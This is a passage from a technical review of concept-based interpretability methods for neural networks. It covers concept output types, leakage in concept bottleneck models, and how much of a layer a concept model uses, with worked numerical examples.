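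On current evidence, labels are the better choice for detecting a concept that people can specify and label reliably. For steering, how a method uses labels matters more than whether it has them. The case for mining unknown concepts is plausible but rests on fewer direct comparisons, partly because a method that needs labels for a concept cannot be tested on discovering it. Peng and colleagues concede that autoencoders may still prove useful for known concepts as well.

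## What the concept model outputs

Labels can record more than whether a concept is present. In a photograph of a pedestrian, an annotator could record that a head is present, outline it, mark its centre or measure its width. The kind of label limits what the concept model can learn to output, and each output type needs its own measure of quality.

| Output type | Labels | What the fit minimises | Suitable measure | Example |
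|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | one answer per image | classification loss | accuracy, F1, AUC | TCAV |
| Mask | an outline in each image | classification loss, summed over cells | intersection over union | Net2Vec |
| Position | a centre point for each instance | classification loss, with "yes" only near the centre | share of centres found within a tolerance | centre-point detection |
| One of several values | one value per image | classification loss over all values | accuracy | CME |
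| A number | one measurement per image | squared error | R² on new images | Regression Concept Vectors |
| Several numbers | several measurements, or pairs of images that differ in the concept | squared error or negative log-likelihood | R² for each number | invertible network |

### Presence, outline and position

The logistic loss is a common classification loss. It converts the score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and equals −log p for an image with the concept and −log(1 − p) for one without. For an image with a head, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. Accuracy can be misleading if the concept is rare. If 5% of images show a head, a model that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate.

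This problem is worse for masks, because most cells of the activation map usually lie outside the concept. Intersection over union avoids it by dividing the number of cells in both the predicted and the true mask by the number in at least one of them. Suppose a head covers 8 cells of a 7 by 7 map, and the model marks 6 cells, of which 4 are correct. Together the masks cover 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 cells, so the intersection over union is 4/10 = 0.4. The model is wrong about 6 of the 49 cells, so its accuracy is 88%. A model that marks nothing would have an accuracy of 84% but an intersection over union of 0.

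Drawing outlines takes much longer than giving yes-or-no answers. CLM, a method by Lucieri and colleagues that Schwalbe reviews, does without outlines. It fits a yes-or-no model, then computes a heatmap for the model's answer and uses it as the mask. Schwalbe describes the results as mediocre.

A mask also doesn't separate instances. Two pedestrians standing close together may produce a single patch of "head" cells, and then the engineer can't count the heads. In 2020, Schwalbe and Schels, and Rabold and colleagues, extended Net2Vec to predict centre points instead of masks. They computed the centre-point labels from existing outlines, so nobody had to annotate the images again.

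Rabold and colleagues applied the method to a network that distinguishes normal faces from scrambled ones, in which an eye and the nose may have swapped places. Both kinds of face contain the same parts, so yes-or-no answers for "eye", "nose" and "mouth" couldn't distinguish them. The researchers replaced the network's later layers with logical rules learned from the concept outputs. Intersection over union is too strict for a model that predicts concept centres, because a prediction one cell away from the true centre scores 0.

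### One of several values

Most methods split a concept with several values, such as "shape", into yes-or-no questions. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, criticise this because it increases the number of concepts to model and allows contradictory answers. The artificial dataset they use, dSprites, has 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis, so five concepts become 3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32 = 113. The answers to "is a square" and "is a heart" may also both be "yes" for the same image. Choosing the value with the highest score removes the contradiction, but scores from separately fitted models may not be comparable.

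CME predicts the value directly and needs few labels:

1. Label a small random set of images, 100 in the case of dSprites, and leave the rest unlabelled.
2. For each layer, record the activations of all the images. Link images with similar activations, and pass the known labels along the links until every image has one. This technique is called label spreading.
3. For each concept, keep the layer whose predictions have the lowest error.
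4. Fit a decision tree or logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the concept values.

The unlabelled images help because they show where activations form clusters. One labelled heart may then be enough to label a whole cluster of hearts.

Kazhdan and colleagues tested CME on two networks that had perfect accuracy, one classifying shape and the other classifying the 18 combinations of shape and size. The model extracted in step 4 gave the same answer as the network for 100% and 99.3% of test images. With concepts from a version of Net2Vec that used yes-or-no questions, agreement was 24.5% and 38.3%. These results do not isolate the effect of splitting the concept, because the baseline also used only one layer and averaged the activations over all positions. Its 24.5% agreement on shape is below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three shapes, which suggests a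 further problem with the baseline.

On bird photographs, where the 112 concepts already had yes-or-no values, CME and Net2Vec had almost equal average F1 scores, at 86.3% and 85.9%. Their performance was similar only on this dataset, although Schwalbe describes it as similar on both. Label spreading performed worse on the bird photographs than logistic regression, which learns only from labelled images.

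Average scores don't show whether errors on different concepts fall on the same images. If a model predicts shape and size with 90% accuracy each, it gets both right on 90% of images when the errors coincide, but on only 80% when they fall on different images. Kazhdan and colleagues therefore report the misprediction overlap, the share of images with at least m relevant concepts wrong. CME got at least four relevant concepts wrong on 25% of the bird images.

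Treating size as six unrelated values also loses their order, so mistaking the largest size for the second largest counts as much as mistaking it for the smallest. A numeric output avoids this.

### A number

Graziani and colleagues developed Regression Concept Vectors because many medical concepts are measurements, such as the area of cell nuclei. Turning this area into a yes-or-no concept would require a cut-off, say 50 square micrometres. Tissue with an average nuclear area of 49 would then get a different label from tissue with 51, while tissue with 200 would get the same label as tissue with 51. A vector fitted to these labels would separate the two groups, but the labels would contain no information about differences within each group.

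The regression instead chooses the concept vector v that minimises

Σⱼ (cⱼ − v·aⱼ)²,

where cⱼ is the measurement for image j and aⱼ the layer's activations. An added constant shifts all the predictions. Take one activation with values 1, 2 and 3 in three images, whose measurements are 2, 3 and 7. The best line is c = 2.5a − 1, which predicts 1.5, 4 and 6.5. The squared errors add up to 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5, while the squared distances of the measurements from their mean of 4 add up to 14. The quality measure is R² = 1 − 1.5/14 = 0.89, so the line accounts for 89% of the variation.

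When there are more activations than images, least squares can usually fit any measurements exactly, even random ones, so R² on the images used for the fit means little. The histopathology experiment used 300 images to fit the concepts, and a flattened layer often has many thousands of activations.

To find out whether a concept matters to the network's answer, Graziani and colleagues take the same derivatives along the concept vector as TCAV, but combine them differently:

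Br = R² × (mean of the derivatives / their standard deviation).

Dividing each concept's score by the largest absolute score among all the concepts then scales the results to between −1 and 1. Suppose R² is 0.8 and the derivatives for four images are 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so Br is 1.6 before scaling. If the derivatives are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 6.5, the mean is still 2, but the standard deviation is 2.6 and Br falls to 0.62. TCAV would give a score of 1 in both cases.

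Graziani and colleagues introduced Br partly because TCAV ignores the magnitude of the derivatives, but Br does not measure their overall magnitude either. Dividing all the derivatives by 1,000 divides their mean and standard deviation by the same factor, so Br does not change. Br is better understood as measuring how consistent a concept's influence is, weighted by how well the layer encodes the concept.

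The researchers applied the method to a network that classifies small patches of lymph-node tissue as tumour or non-tumour with 92% accuracy. They measured six properties of nuclei in breast tissue from another dataset: area, elongation, the Euler number (the number of connected regions minus the number of holes) and three texture measures.

| Concept | TCAV score | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast within nuclei | 0.75 | 0.25 |
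| Texture correlation (how closely the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related) | 0.1 | −1 |

Higher contrast pushed the network towards "tumour", and higher texture correlation pushed it towards "non-tumour". Texture correlation's value of −1 means only that its score was the strongest of the six. The contrast result fits pathologists' grading system, which treats unusually dark nuclei as a warning sign. It also fits a simpler analysis without concept vectors, in which contrast had the highest correlation with the network's output (0.41).

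Br was most useful for the Euler number. The regression for this concept was so unstable that its vector was probably random. Over 30 repetitions, the TCAV score still differed from chance with a p-value of 0.01, which was the researchers' threshold. Because Br is weighted by the quality of the regression fit, it did not differ from chance, with a p-value of 1.0.

### Several numbers

A concept may require more than one number to describe. Schwalbe's example is weather, with separate values for raininess and cloudiness. If annotators have measured both, two regressions are enough to model the concept, and their vectors span a plane in latent space.

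Esser and colleagues (2020) instead use an invertible network, which Schwalbe describes. The network turns a layer's activations into a new vector of the same length, and its inverse recovers the original activations exactly. Each concept gets a group of entries in the new vector. Other entries hold whatever else the layer encodes, which the inverse also needs. The labels are pairs of images that differ in a concept, such as an unsmiling face and a smiling one, so nobody has to measure the concept. Training associates the concept with the difference between the two images' vectors. Networks of this type usually learn by maximising the likelihood of the data. An analyst can test the result by changing only the entries for "smile", converting the vector back into activations, and checking whether the later layers respond as they would to a smile.

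Recent work has found concepts in language models that a single direction describes poorly. *Capsule Lens* (2026) credits Engels and colleagues (2024) with showing that days of the week and months form circles that cannot be broken down into one-dimensional features. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds that numbers form helices and emotions form circles. It warns that linear concept models may recover only local pieces of such structures.

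A concept model can perform badly on a concept that the layer encodes perfectly if its output type does not fit the encoding. Suppose a layer represents the seven days as equally spaced points on a circle, so that day k, with Monday as 0, has the activations (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). A linear yes-or-no model detects Monday perfectly, because the first activation is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for every other day. Similar models work for the other six days, but their success would not reveal that the days form a cycle. A linear regression that predicts the day's number does badly, with an R² of 0.66. It predicts 2 (Wednesday) for Monday and 4 (Friday) for Sunday.

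Choosing an output type that fits the concept's structure would avoid this mistake. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) defines a concept as a space of possible values. For presence or absence, this space is two points; for time, a line; and for positions on the Earth's surface, a sphere. The network may represent a line as a curve and a circle as a loop, and either may bend through more dimensions than the concept has. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found such a curve for the mean of a normal distribution. A classifier could separate the means at every layer, but the curvature limited the range over which any single direction was valid.

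Some papers question whether the circle is the basic unit. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reconstructs geometric structure from the activations of one-dimensional autoencoder features, without using their directions. If the feature for Monday is also slightly active on Sunday and Tuesday, and the other six features follow the same pattern, the overlaps alone arrange the days in a ring. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) likewise notes that strongly correlated linear concepts can produce non-linear structures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) agrees that autoencoders cover a curved structure with many local features, but treats this as a defect because no individual feature reveals the shape. The disagreement is mostly about which description to call fundamental. On either view, an analyst needs at least two numbers to locate a day in the cycle.

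### What the label records and what the model passes on

In Schwalbe's tables, the bottleneck model by Koh and colleagues has a yes-or-no output. In the table by Knab and colleagues, its concept activations are continuous. Both entries are correct. The labels record only whether a concept is present, but the model passes on a score such as 0.8. Knab and colleagues divide these scores into three forms:

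- Continuous scores are the most common. They are easy to train and can express degrees, but they may make explanations and corrections less reliable.
- Discrete scores take fixed values such as 0 and 1. They suit logical rules, but are harder to train and may be too rigid for concepts that come in degrees.
- Distributional scores give a probability distribution over the possible values, which is useful when labels are noisy. They require more computation.

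Some models combine continuous and discrete scores.

The form of the score and the type of label need separate names because the same score can mean different things depending on the label. If annotators measured the amount of rain, a score of 0.5 may mean drizzle. If they recorded only whether it was raining, the score expresses uncertainty about whether it was. Knab and colleagues point out that a score of 0 is also ambiguous. For "outdoors", it could mean weak evidence for the concept, evidence against it, or no information. Someone who corrects a score to 0 may intend one of these meanings when the rest of the model has learned another.

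### Leakage

Continuous scores are especially prone to leakage because they can carry information beyond the concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no" and gave no help with the task. They trained one network to output a probability for each concept, froze it, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the two probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

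The probabilities varied with each image's position relative to the model's decision boundary and had little relation to 4s and 5s. For example, a 9 might get 0.02 for "is a 4" and a 0 might get 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but a second network can learn to use the difference. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. Concepts defined by random planes through the input space also leaked information, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts.

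Training the concepts separately from the task therefore did not prevent leakage, and joint training can make it much stronger. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the bottleneck had units for only two of them. The true labels for those two concepts determine the answer half the time and leave it at even odds otherwise. The best possible AUC from those labels alone is 0.875, because a quarter of all pairs of positive and negative examples are tied and each tie counts as half an error. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two units also encoded information about the third concept, predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75.

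*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger of leakage with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, the unit for "tumour grade" may learn to encode spread as well. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes the information about spread too, which affects the recommendation.

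They also propose a score for leakage about the task:

max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)).

Here c is the true concept label, ĉ is the model's score and y is the correct answer to the task. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about y. In the digit experiment c is always "no", so I(c, y) is zero and any information in ĉ about whether the digit is odd or even counts as leakage. A similar score measures how much more information the predicted concepts contain about one another than the true concepts do.

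Measuring accuracy alone can fail to detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models that had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the task and differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. Giving the concepts more weight reduced leakage in their experiments but did not eliminate it.

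Another remedy adds unlabeled units to the bottleneck to hold information that the listed concepts lack. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* traces this idea to the view that leakage occurs because the bottleneck is too small. When Mahinpei and colleagues added such a unit for the missing third concept, the unit did not reliably learn that concept and sometimes contained information about the other two. Making the concept representations uncorrelated did not work either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

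Thresholding each score to 0 or 1 is more effective. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with continuous scores were accurate on two tasks designed so that the concepts were useless. With thresholded scores, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. The paper recommends repeating the prediction with random units switched off, thresholding each result and averaging the answers, which keeps an estimate of uncertainty. On a handwritten-digit task, however, repetition did not improve on a single thresholded prediction.

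Researchers disagree about whether thresholding removes all leakage. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model with binary concepts and independent training by definition cannot leak, and their leakage scores for such models were close to zero. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. These findings are compatible because the leakage scores are computed from single concepts or pairs, while a predictor uses all the concepts together. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of image, even if none of the questions is relevant to the task.

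*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth keeping. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts may be too inaccurate to be useful. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, an independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well.

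The second model could still benefit from corrections because its training included an extra term, the error on the task when the true concept values are supplied. This term encourages the predictor to use the concept units for the concepts and the other units for everything else. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two models that differed only in their random seed. Without the extra term, an average of 2.0 were the same.

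This is good evidence that a leaky model can be corrected, but weaker evidence that its explanations are adequate. Comparing the top five weights does not show how much the 500 unnamed units contribute together, and the accuracy difference of almost 26 percentage points suggests that they contribute a great deal. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that no model can explain everything with an incomplete list of concepts. A strict bottleneck with discrete scores is less accurate, but its answer depends only on the values it displays. The engineer who has to vouch for a pedestrian detector may value that more than accuracy, while a doctor who mainly wants to correct mistakes may prefer the leaky model.

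## How much of the latent space the concept model sees

A mask has a separate value for each cell of the activation map, and most models that produce masks compute each value from a small part of the layer. A model that gives one yes-or-no answer for a whole image can use every activation. In a layer with 7 by 7 cells and 512 channels, a linear concept model may therefore have between 1 and 25,088 weights, excluding the bias.

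| Input scope | Weights | What one score depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | 25,088 | every activation, with a separate weight for each cell and channel | TCAV |
| Window of 3 by 3 cells | 4,608 | a cell and its neighbours | centre-point detection |
| One cell | 512 | all channels at one position | Net2Vec, masks |
| Pooled layer | 512 | each channel's average over all positions | Net2Vec, yes or no |
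| One channel | 1 | one channel at one position | Network Dissection |

A channel contains 49 activations, but Network Dissection treats every position alike, so it needs only one weight, or in practice just a threshold.

Schwalbe describes all of these scopes, but the review's table of supervised post-hoc methods lists only full layer, window and pixel. Network Dissection and Net2Vec appear under "pixel", although Network Dissection uses a single channel and Net2Vec uses all channels. Pooled methods appear under "full layer" because Schwalbe regards pooling as a way to save memory. Both groupings hide differences in what the methods can detect.

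### Single channels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) compares every channel of a network with 1,197 concepts that people labelled in images, mostly pixel by pixel. The procedure involves no training.

1. For each channel, find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
2. Enlarge the channel's activation map to the size of the image, interpolating between cells, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
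3. Compute the intersection over union of the marked pixels and each concept's outlines, summed over the images.
4. Label the channel with the best-matching concept if the result exceeds 0.04.

The pass mark is low partly because a channel marks only 0.5% of the image area. If a concept fills 5% of the area, the channel can cover at most a tenth of the concept, so its intersection over union cannot exceed 0.1. For a concept that fills 12.5%, the limit is 0.04. These limits are approximate because the method scores each concept only on images with labels of the same category, but they suggest that large concepts such as "sky" are at a disadvantage.

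Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels described the image regions that activated each channel most strongly. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, people accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The test covered only channels that people had already found interpretable.

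A match between a channel and a word would mean little if random directions in latent space matched words just as often. To test this, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the latent space of that last layer, turning each of its 256 channels into a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network could reverse it, but the number of different concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

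For example, suppose a layer has two channels, one responding to lamps with strength l and the other to wheels with strength w. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the new channels are (l + w)/√2 and (w − l)/√2. The first responds equally to lamps and wheels. The second still detects wheels, but neither detects lamps specifically. A weighted sum can still recover the lamp response, because subtracting the second new channel from the first and dividing by √2 gives l. The result of a single-channel method therefore depends on the network's axes, while a linear model with one weight per channel can work equally well after any rotation of the layer.

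### One weight per channel

Fong and Vedaldi doubted that single channels could be enough, since a layer usually has far fewer channels than a network needs concepts. Their mask model computes, at each cell,

w₁·[a₁ > T₁] + w₂·[a₂ > T₂] + … + w_K·[a_K > T_K],

where each bracket is 1 if the channel exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. The thresholds follow the same 0.5% rule as in Network Dissection. The model marks the cell if the sum is above zero. In a layer of 256 channels, an average of 256 × 0.005 = 1.3 channels exceed their thresholds at any one cell, so the sum usually has very few terms, and the model never marks a cell where every channel stays below its threshold.

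They fitted these weights for 682 outlined concepts in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and also fitted yes-or-no models on pooled activations. The table shows the share of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the best single channel.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Yes or no | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

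For some colours, the combination of channels scored up to four times as high as the best single channel. The average improvement on masks was two- to fourfold for networks trained on labelled images and five- to sixfold for networks trained without labels, which suggests that the latter spread concepts over more channels.

A single channel is a special case of the weighted sum, with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, so if the learned weights do worse than a single channel, the problem must be in how they were fitted. Most failures involved concepts with few training images, where the weights overfitted, or objects that filled less than 1% of the image.

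However, most concepts do not need the whole layer. When Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights, masks were best with 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. For yes-or-no answers, most kinds of concept needed about 50 channels, but scenes needed about 15. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* uses the 16-channel version as a separate baseline, between a single channel and a full cell.

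### What pooling loses and what position adds

For example, a map might have 2 by 2 cells and one channel, where a strong response indicates the concept. An analyst fits a full-layer model on images that show the concept only at the top left and images that produce no response. The other three cells are always zero in these images, so their weights don't affect the fit and can stay at zero. The result might be weights of (1, 0, 0, 0) and a constant of −2. A cell-wise model marks any cell with a response above 2.

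| Image | Activations (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) | Average | Full-layer answer | Cells marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept at top left | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | yes (score 2) | top left |
| Concept at bottom right | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | no (score −2) | bottom right |
| Weak response everywhere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | no (score −1) | none |

All three images have the same average, so no pooled model can tell them apart. The full-layer model misses the concept at the bottom right, and only the cell-wise model is correct about all three images. Taking the maximum instead of the average would separate the first two images from the third. With several channels, averaging loses less information because other channels may differ between the images, but small objects remain a problem. In a 7 by 7 map, a response of 4 in a single cell raises the average by only 0.08.

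Pooled and cell-wise linear models are closely related. For any weights w and constant b, the average of the 49 cell-wise scores is

(1/49) Σ (w·a + b) = w·ā + b,

where the sum runs over the cells' activations a, and ā is their average. A pooled model thus returns the mean of the cell-wise scores and discards their positions. It is also equivalent to a full-layer model that repeats the same 512 weights, divided by 49, in every cell. Sharing weights across positions prevents the fit from favouring the top left, and it leaves far fewer weights to estimate from a small set of examples.

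The two scopes can still lead to different weights for the same word. In Fong and Vedaldi's experiments, the vectors most similar to "dog" were "cat" and "horse" when the model predicted masks, with cosine similarities of 0.81 and 0.73, but "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) when it gave yes-or-no answers from pooled activations. This is probably because a pooled model can use anything that tends to appear in the same picture as a dog, while a mask model has to pick out the dog's own cells. The comparison also changes the output type, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the scope.

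A cell-wise model finds a concept wherever it appears but has little context. A round, dark shape encoded in one cell's activations could be a head or a ball, and shoulders in the cell below would help to decide which. For this reason, Schwalbe and Schels gave their centre-point model a window of several cells. A window of 3 by 3 cells has nine times as many weights as one cell, but the model still uses the same weights at every position. Even a single cell has some context, because its activations usually depend on an area of the image larger than the square it stands for.

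The amount of the image that one cell covers also matters, and it can vary a lot even within one network. Fong and Vedaldi got worse masks from the last layer of GoogLeNet, which has a 7 by 7 grid of cells, than from a VGG16 layer with a 14 by 14 grid. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 by 14 grid gave better masks than the VGG16 layer.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested whether concept vectors depend on position in real networks as they do in the toy example. They created a dataset called Elements, in which each image is 256 pixels wide and contains four shapes of 48 to 80 pixels. Because they controlled the colour, texture and position of every shape, they could define classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and train a network to recognise them. They then fitted full-layer vectors for "striped" on three sets of positive examples, with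 stripes anywhere, only on the left or only on the right, and used random images as negative examples.

Arranging a vector's entries in the shape of the activation map and computing the length of each cell's part shows where the vector has its weight. A vector with 25,088 entries becomes a 7 by 7 map of these lengths, called spatial norms. A cell with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the derivative that TCAV uses. The vectors for stripes on the left and on the right had their largest norms in roughly the matching parts of the map. Vectors fitted on examples with stripes anywhere had even norms on average. Position preferences cancel out over many runs, so single vectors may still have favoured some positions. In a network trained on photographs, examples with stripes only at the edges or only in the middle gave similar results.

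The TCAV scores changed accordingly. For "striped triangles on the left", the scores were high for "striped", "triangle" and the left-hand version of each. Scores for the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from those for random vectors. An analyst whose striped examples all showed stripes on the right could therefore conclude that stripes do not matter to this class. The experiment shows that biased examples can have this effect, but not how often ordinary collections of concept images are biased enough to cause it.

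Some concepts depend on position. Nicolson and colleagues examined a skin-cancer classifier for the concept "dark corners", which a circular aperture leaves in some photographs. A cell-wise model could detect the darkness but would have difficulty telling a black corner from a black patch elsewhere, whereas a full-layer model can give the corners separate weights. Nicolson and colleagues recommend using spatial norms to check that a vector depends on position if and only if the concept does. The vector for a ruler, for example, should not depend on position, because a ruler may lie anywhere in the picture.

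### Cells in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. In each layer, self-attention adds information from all the patches to each token, using weights that it computes from the tokens. It can carry information across the whole image in one step, whereas a convolutional layer passes information only between nearby positions.

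For example, two image patches might each have one activation that responds to heads. The first patch shows a head and has an activation of 4, and the second shows sky and has an activation of 0. If self-attention adds half of the first activation to the second, the sky patch's activation becomes 2. A cell-wise model with a threshold of 1 then marks both patches as containing a head, because the sky patch's token now contains information about a head even though the patch doesn't show one.

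In a transformer, "one token" is therefore still a well-defined input scope with a fixed number of weights, but a token's position no longer reliably indicates where the concept is. To get around this, Lee and colleagues suggest locating the concept with a heatmap of a full-layer model's answer, as CLM does in convolutional networks. They also suggest combining the transformer's coarse patches with heatmaps, or training a sparse autoencoder on the activations. Stassin and colleagues discuss converting the tokens into something like an activation map so that existing methods apply.

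Position-dependent concept vectors are probably a problem in transformers too. Nicolson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that they exist there, where spatial norms cannot be used to detect them.

### Tokens in language models

In a language model, tokens are words or parts of words, and their number varies from text to text. A full-layer model with a separate weight for every activation would need a different number of weights for each text length. Analysts therefore have to choose one token or combine several.

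A single token in the middle of the text works if the analyst knows where the concept should appear, such as at the last token of a person's name. To classify whole texts, many researchers use the last token. In most language models, each token can include information only from itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one can include information from the entire text. Some of that information may still be missing, because the network uses the last token to predict what comes next.

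Averaging over tokens has the same weakness as pooling an image. Suppose a concept model gives the three tokens of one text scores of 0, 0 and 6, and those of another text 2, 2 and 2. Both averages are 2, but the maximum is 6 for the first text and 2 for the second. The maximum depends on a single token, so one false alarm can produce a "yes" for the whole text. Jørgensen and Hansen's measure, the share of tokens on which a feature is active, reduces this risk but can miss a concept that appears only once.

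A learned weighting lets the model choose. It uses a second vector, q, to decide how much each token counts:

score = Σₜ αₜ(w·aₜ) + b, where αₜ = exp(q·aₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·aₛ).

The weights α are positive and add up to 1. If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the score is based on the average. If q·a is 0, 0 and 3 for the tokens of the first text, the third token gets a weight of 0.91, and the score is about 5.5 plus b. Including q doubles the number of parameters to fit, which matters when there are few labelled texts.

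Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments showed that the choice of input scope can determine which method performs better in a comparison. Anyone comparing two concept models for text should therefore give both the same tokens, or say how much of the difference in results comes from the scope.

A similar choice arises when a method combines information from many tokens during fitting. The Jacobian lens is a linear map that translates activations in the middle of a language model into words. Its original version averages derivatives over many token positions with equal weight, although some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, computes a separate map for each group and combines the maps with learned weights, so the result is still a single linear map per layer. In practice, the weights mostly discard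 the groups that give poor results. The new lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, but the weighting may not be the only reason, because the new version also changes how the derivatives are computed and filters out spurious words.

### Several layers

Schwalbe defines basic concept analysis as a search in one layer, chosen beforehand, so the three questions have no option for a concept model that uses several layers. Lee and colleagues mention two such approaches, concept vectors with weights for more than one layer and methods that cluster activations from several layers together. In the simplest case, an analyst enlarges a 7 by 7 map with 512 channels to match a 14 by 14 map with 256 channels, then joins their channels at each position. The cell-wise model then has 768 weights.

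Most researchers instead fit a separate model for each layer, or keep the layer with the lowest error, as CME does for each concept. To compare the results, they need to know whether "striped" in one layer means the same as "striped" in the next. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations always has the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's activations. This can be impossible even in a very simple network, such as one where the step between two layers replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to −2 changes nothing, so no single vector in the later layer matches both cases.

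One proof shows that concept vectors in two layers can be consistent only if the function between the layers is linear, apart from a component that is periodic along the concept vector. Trained networks are unlikely to meet this condition. For the concept "striped" in ResNet-50, even a vector optimised to match the one in the previous layer had some error. Ordinary concept vectors had more error, and random vectors had the most. Concept vectors in neighbouring layers are therefore related but not equivalent.

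The disagreement can affect the conclusion about a class. "Striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer. Earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it, although the classifiers for stripes were more than 96% accurate in every layer. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues checked whether each layer's TCAV score was above or below the score for random vectors. Their consistency score is 1 if the scores for all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

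Over 96 pairs of class and concept in ResNet-50, the average score was 0.868, which means that about 93% of the layers were on the majority side. In a small network trained on Elements, the average was 0.841. Complete disagreement was rare, occurring in 2.1% of pairs in ResNet-50 and 5.5% in the smaller network. But 14% of the pairs in ResNet-50 and 23% in the smaller network scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority. Because this happens so often, a TCAV score from one layer is weak evidence about the whole network, and Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers.

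### Single units again

Most researchers followed Net2Vec and TCAV in using combinations of units for several years, then turned to sparse autoencoders. In 2026, several groups argued for returning to single units, this time in language models.

A transformer's MLP blocks process each token separately. Each neuron in these blocks computes one number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. A neuron is therefore both a single unit inside its block and a direction in the residual stream, so whether a concept belongs to a unit or a direction depends partly on where the analyst looks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. One reason given is that superposition everywhere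 would cause too much interference.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative values count separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

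Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons that expand to related concepts during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call its inputs unrelated. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

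The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests how important those weak activations are. It uses a model that sends each token to a few of its many expert blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could also predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. This was a fairly easy test, because the alternative was random text.

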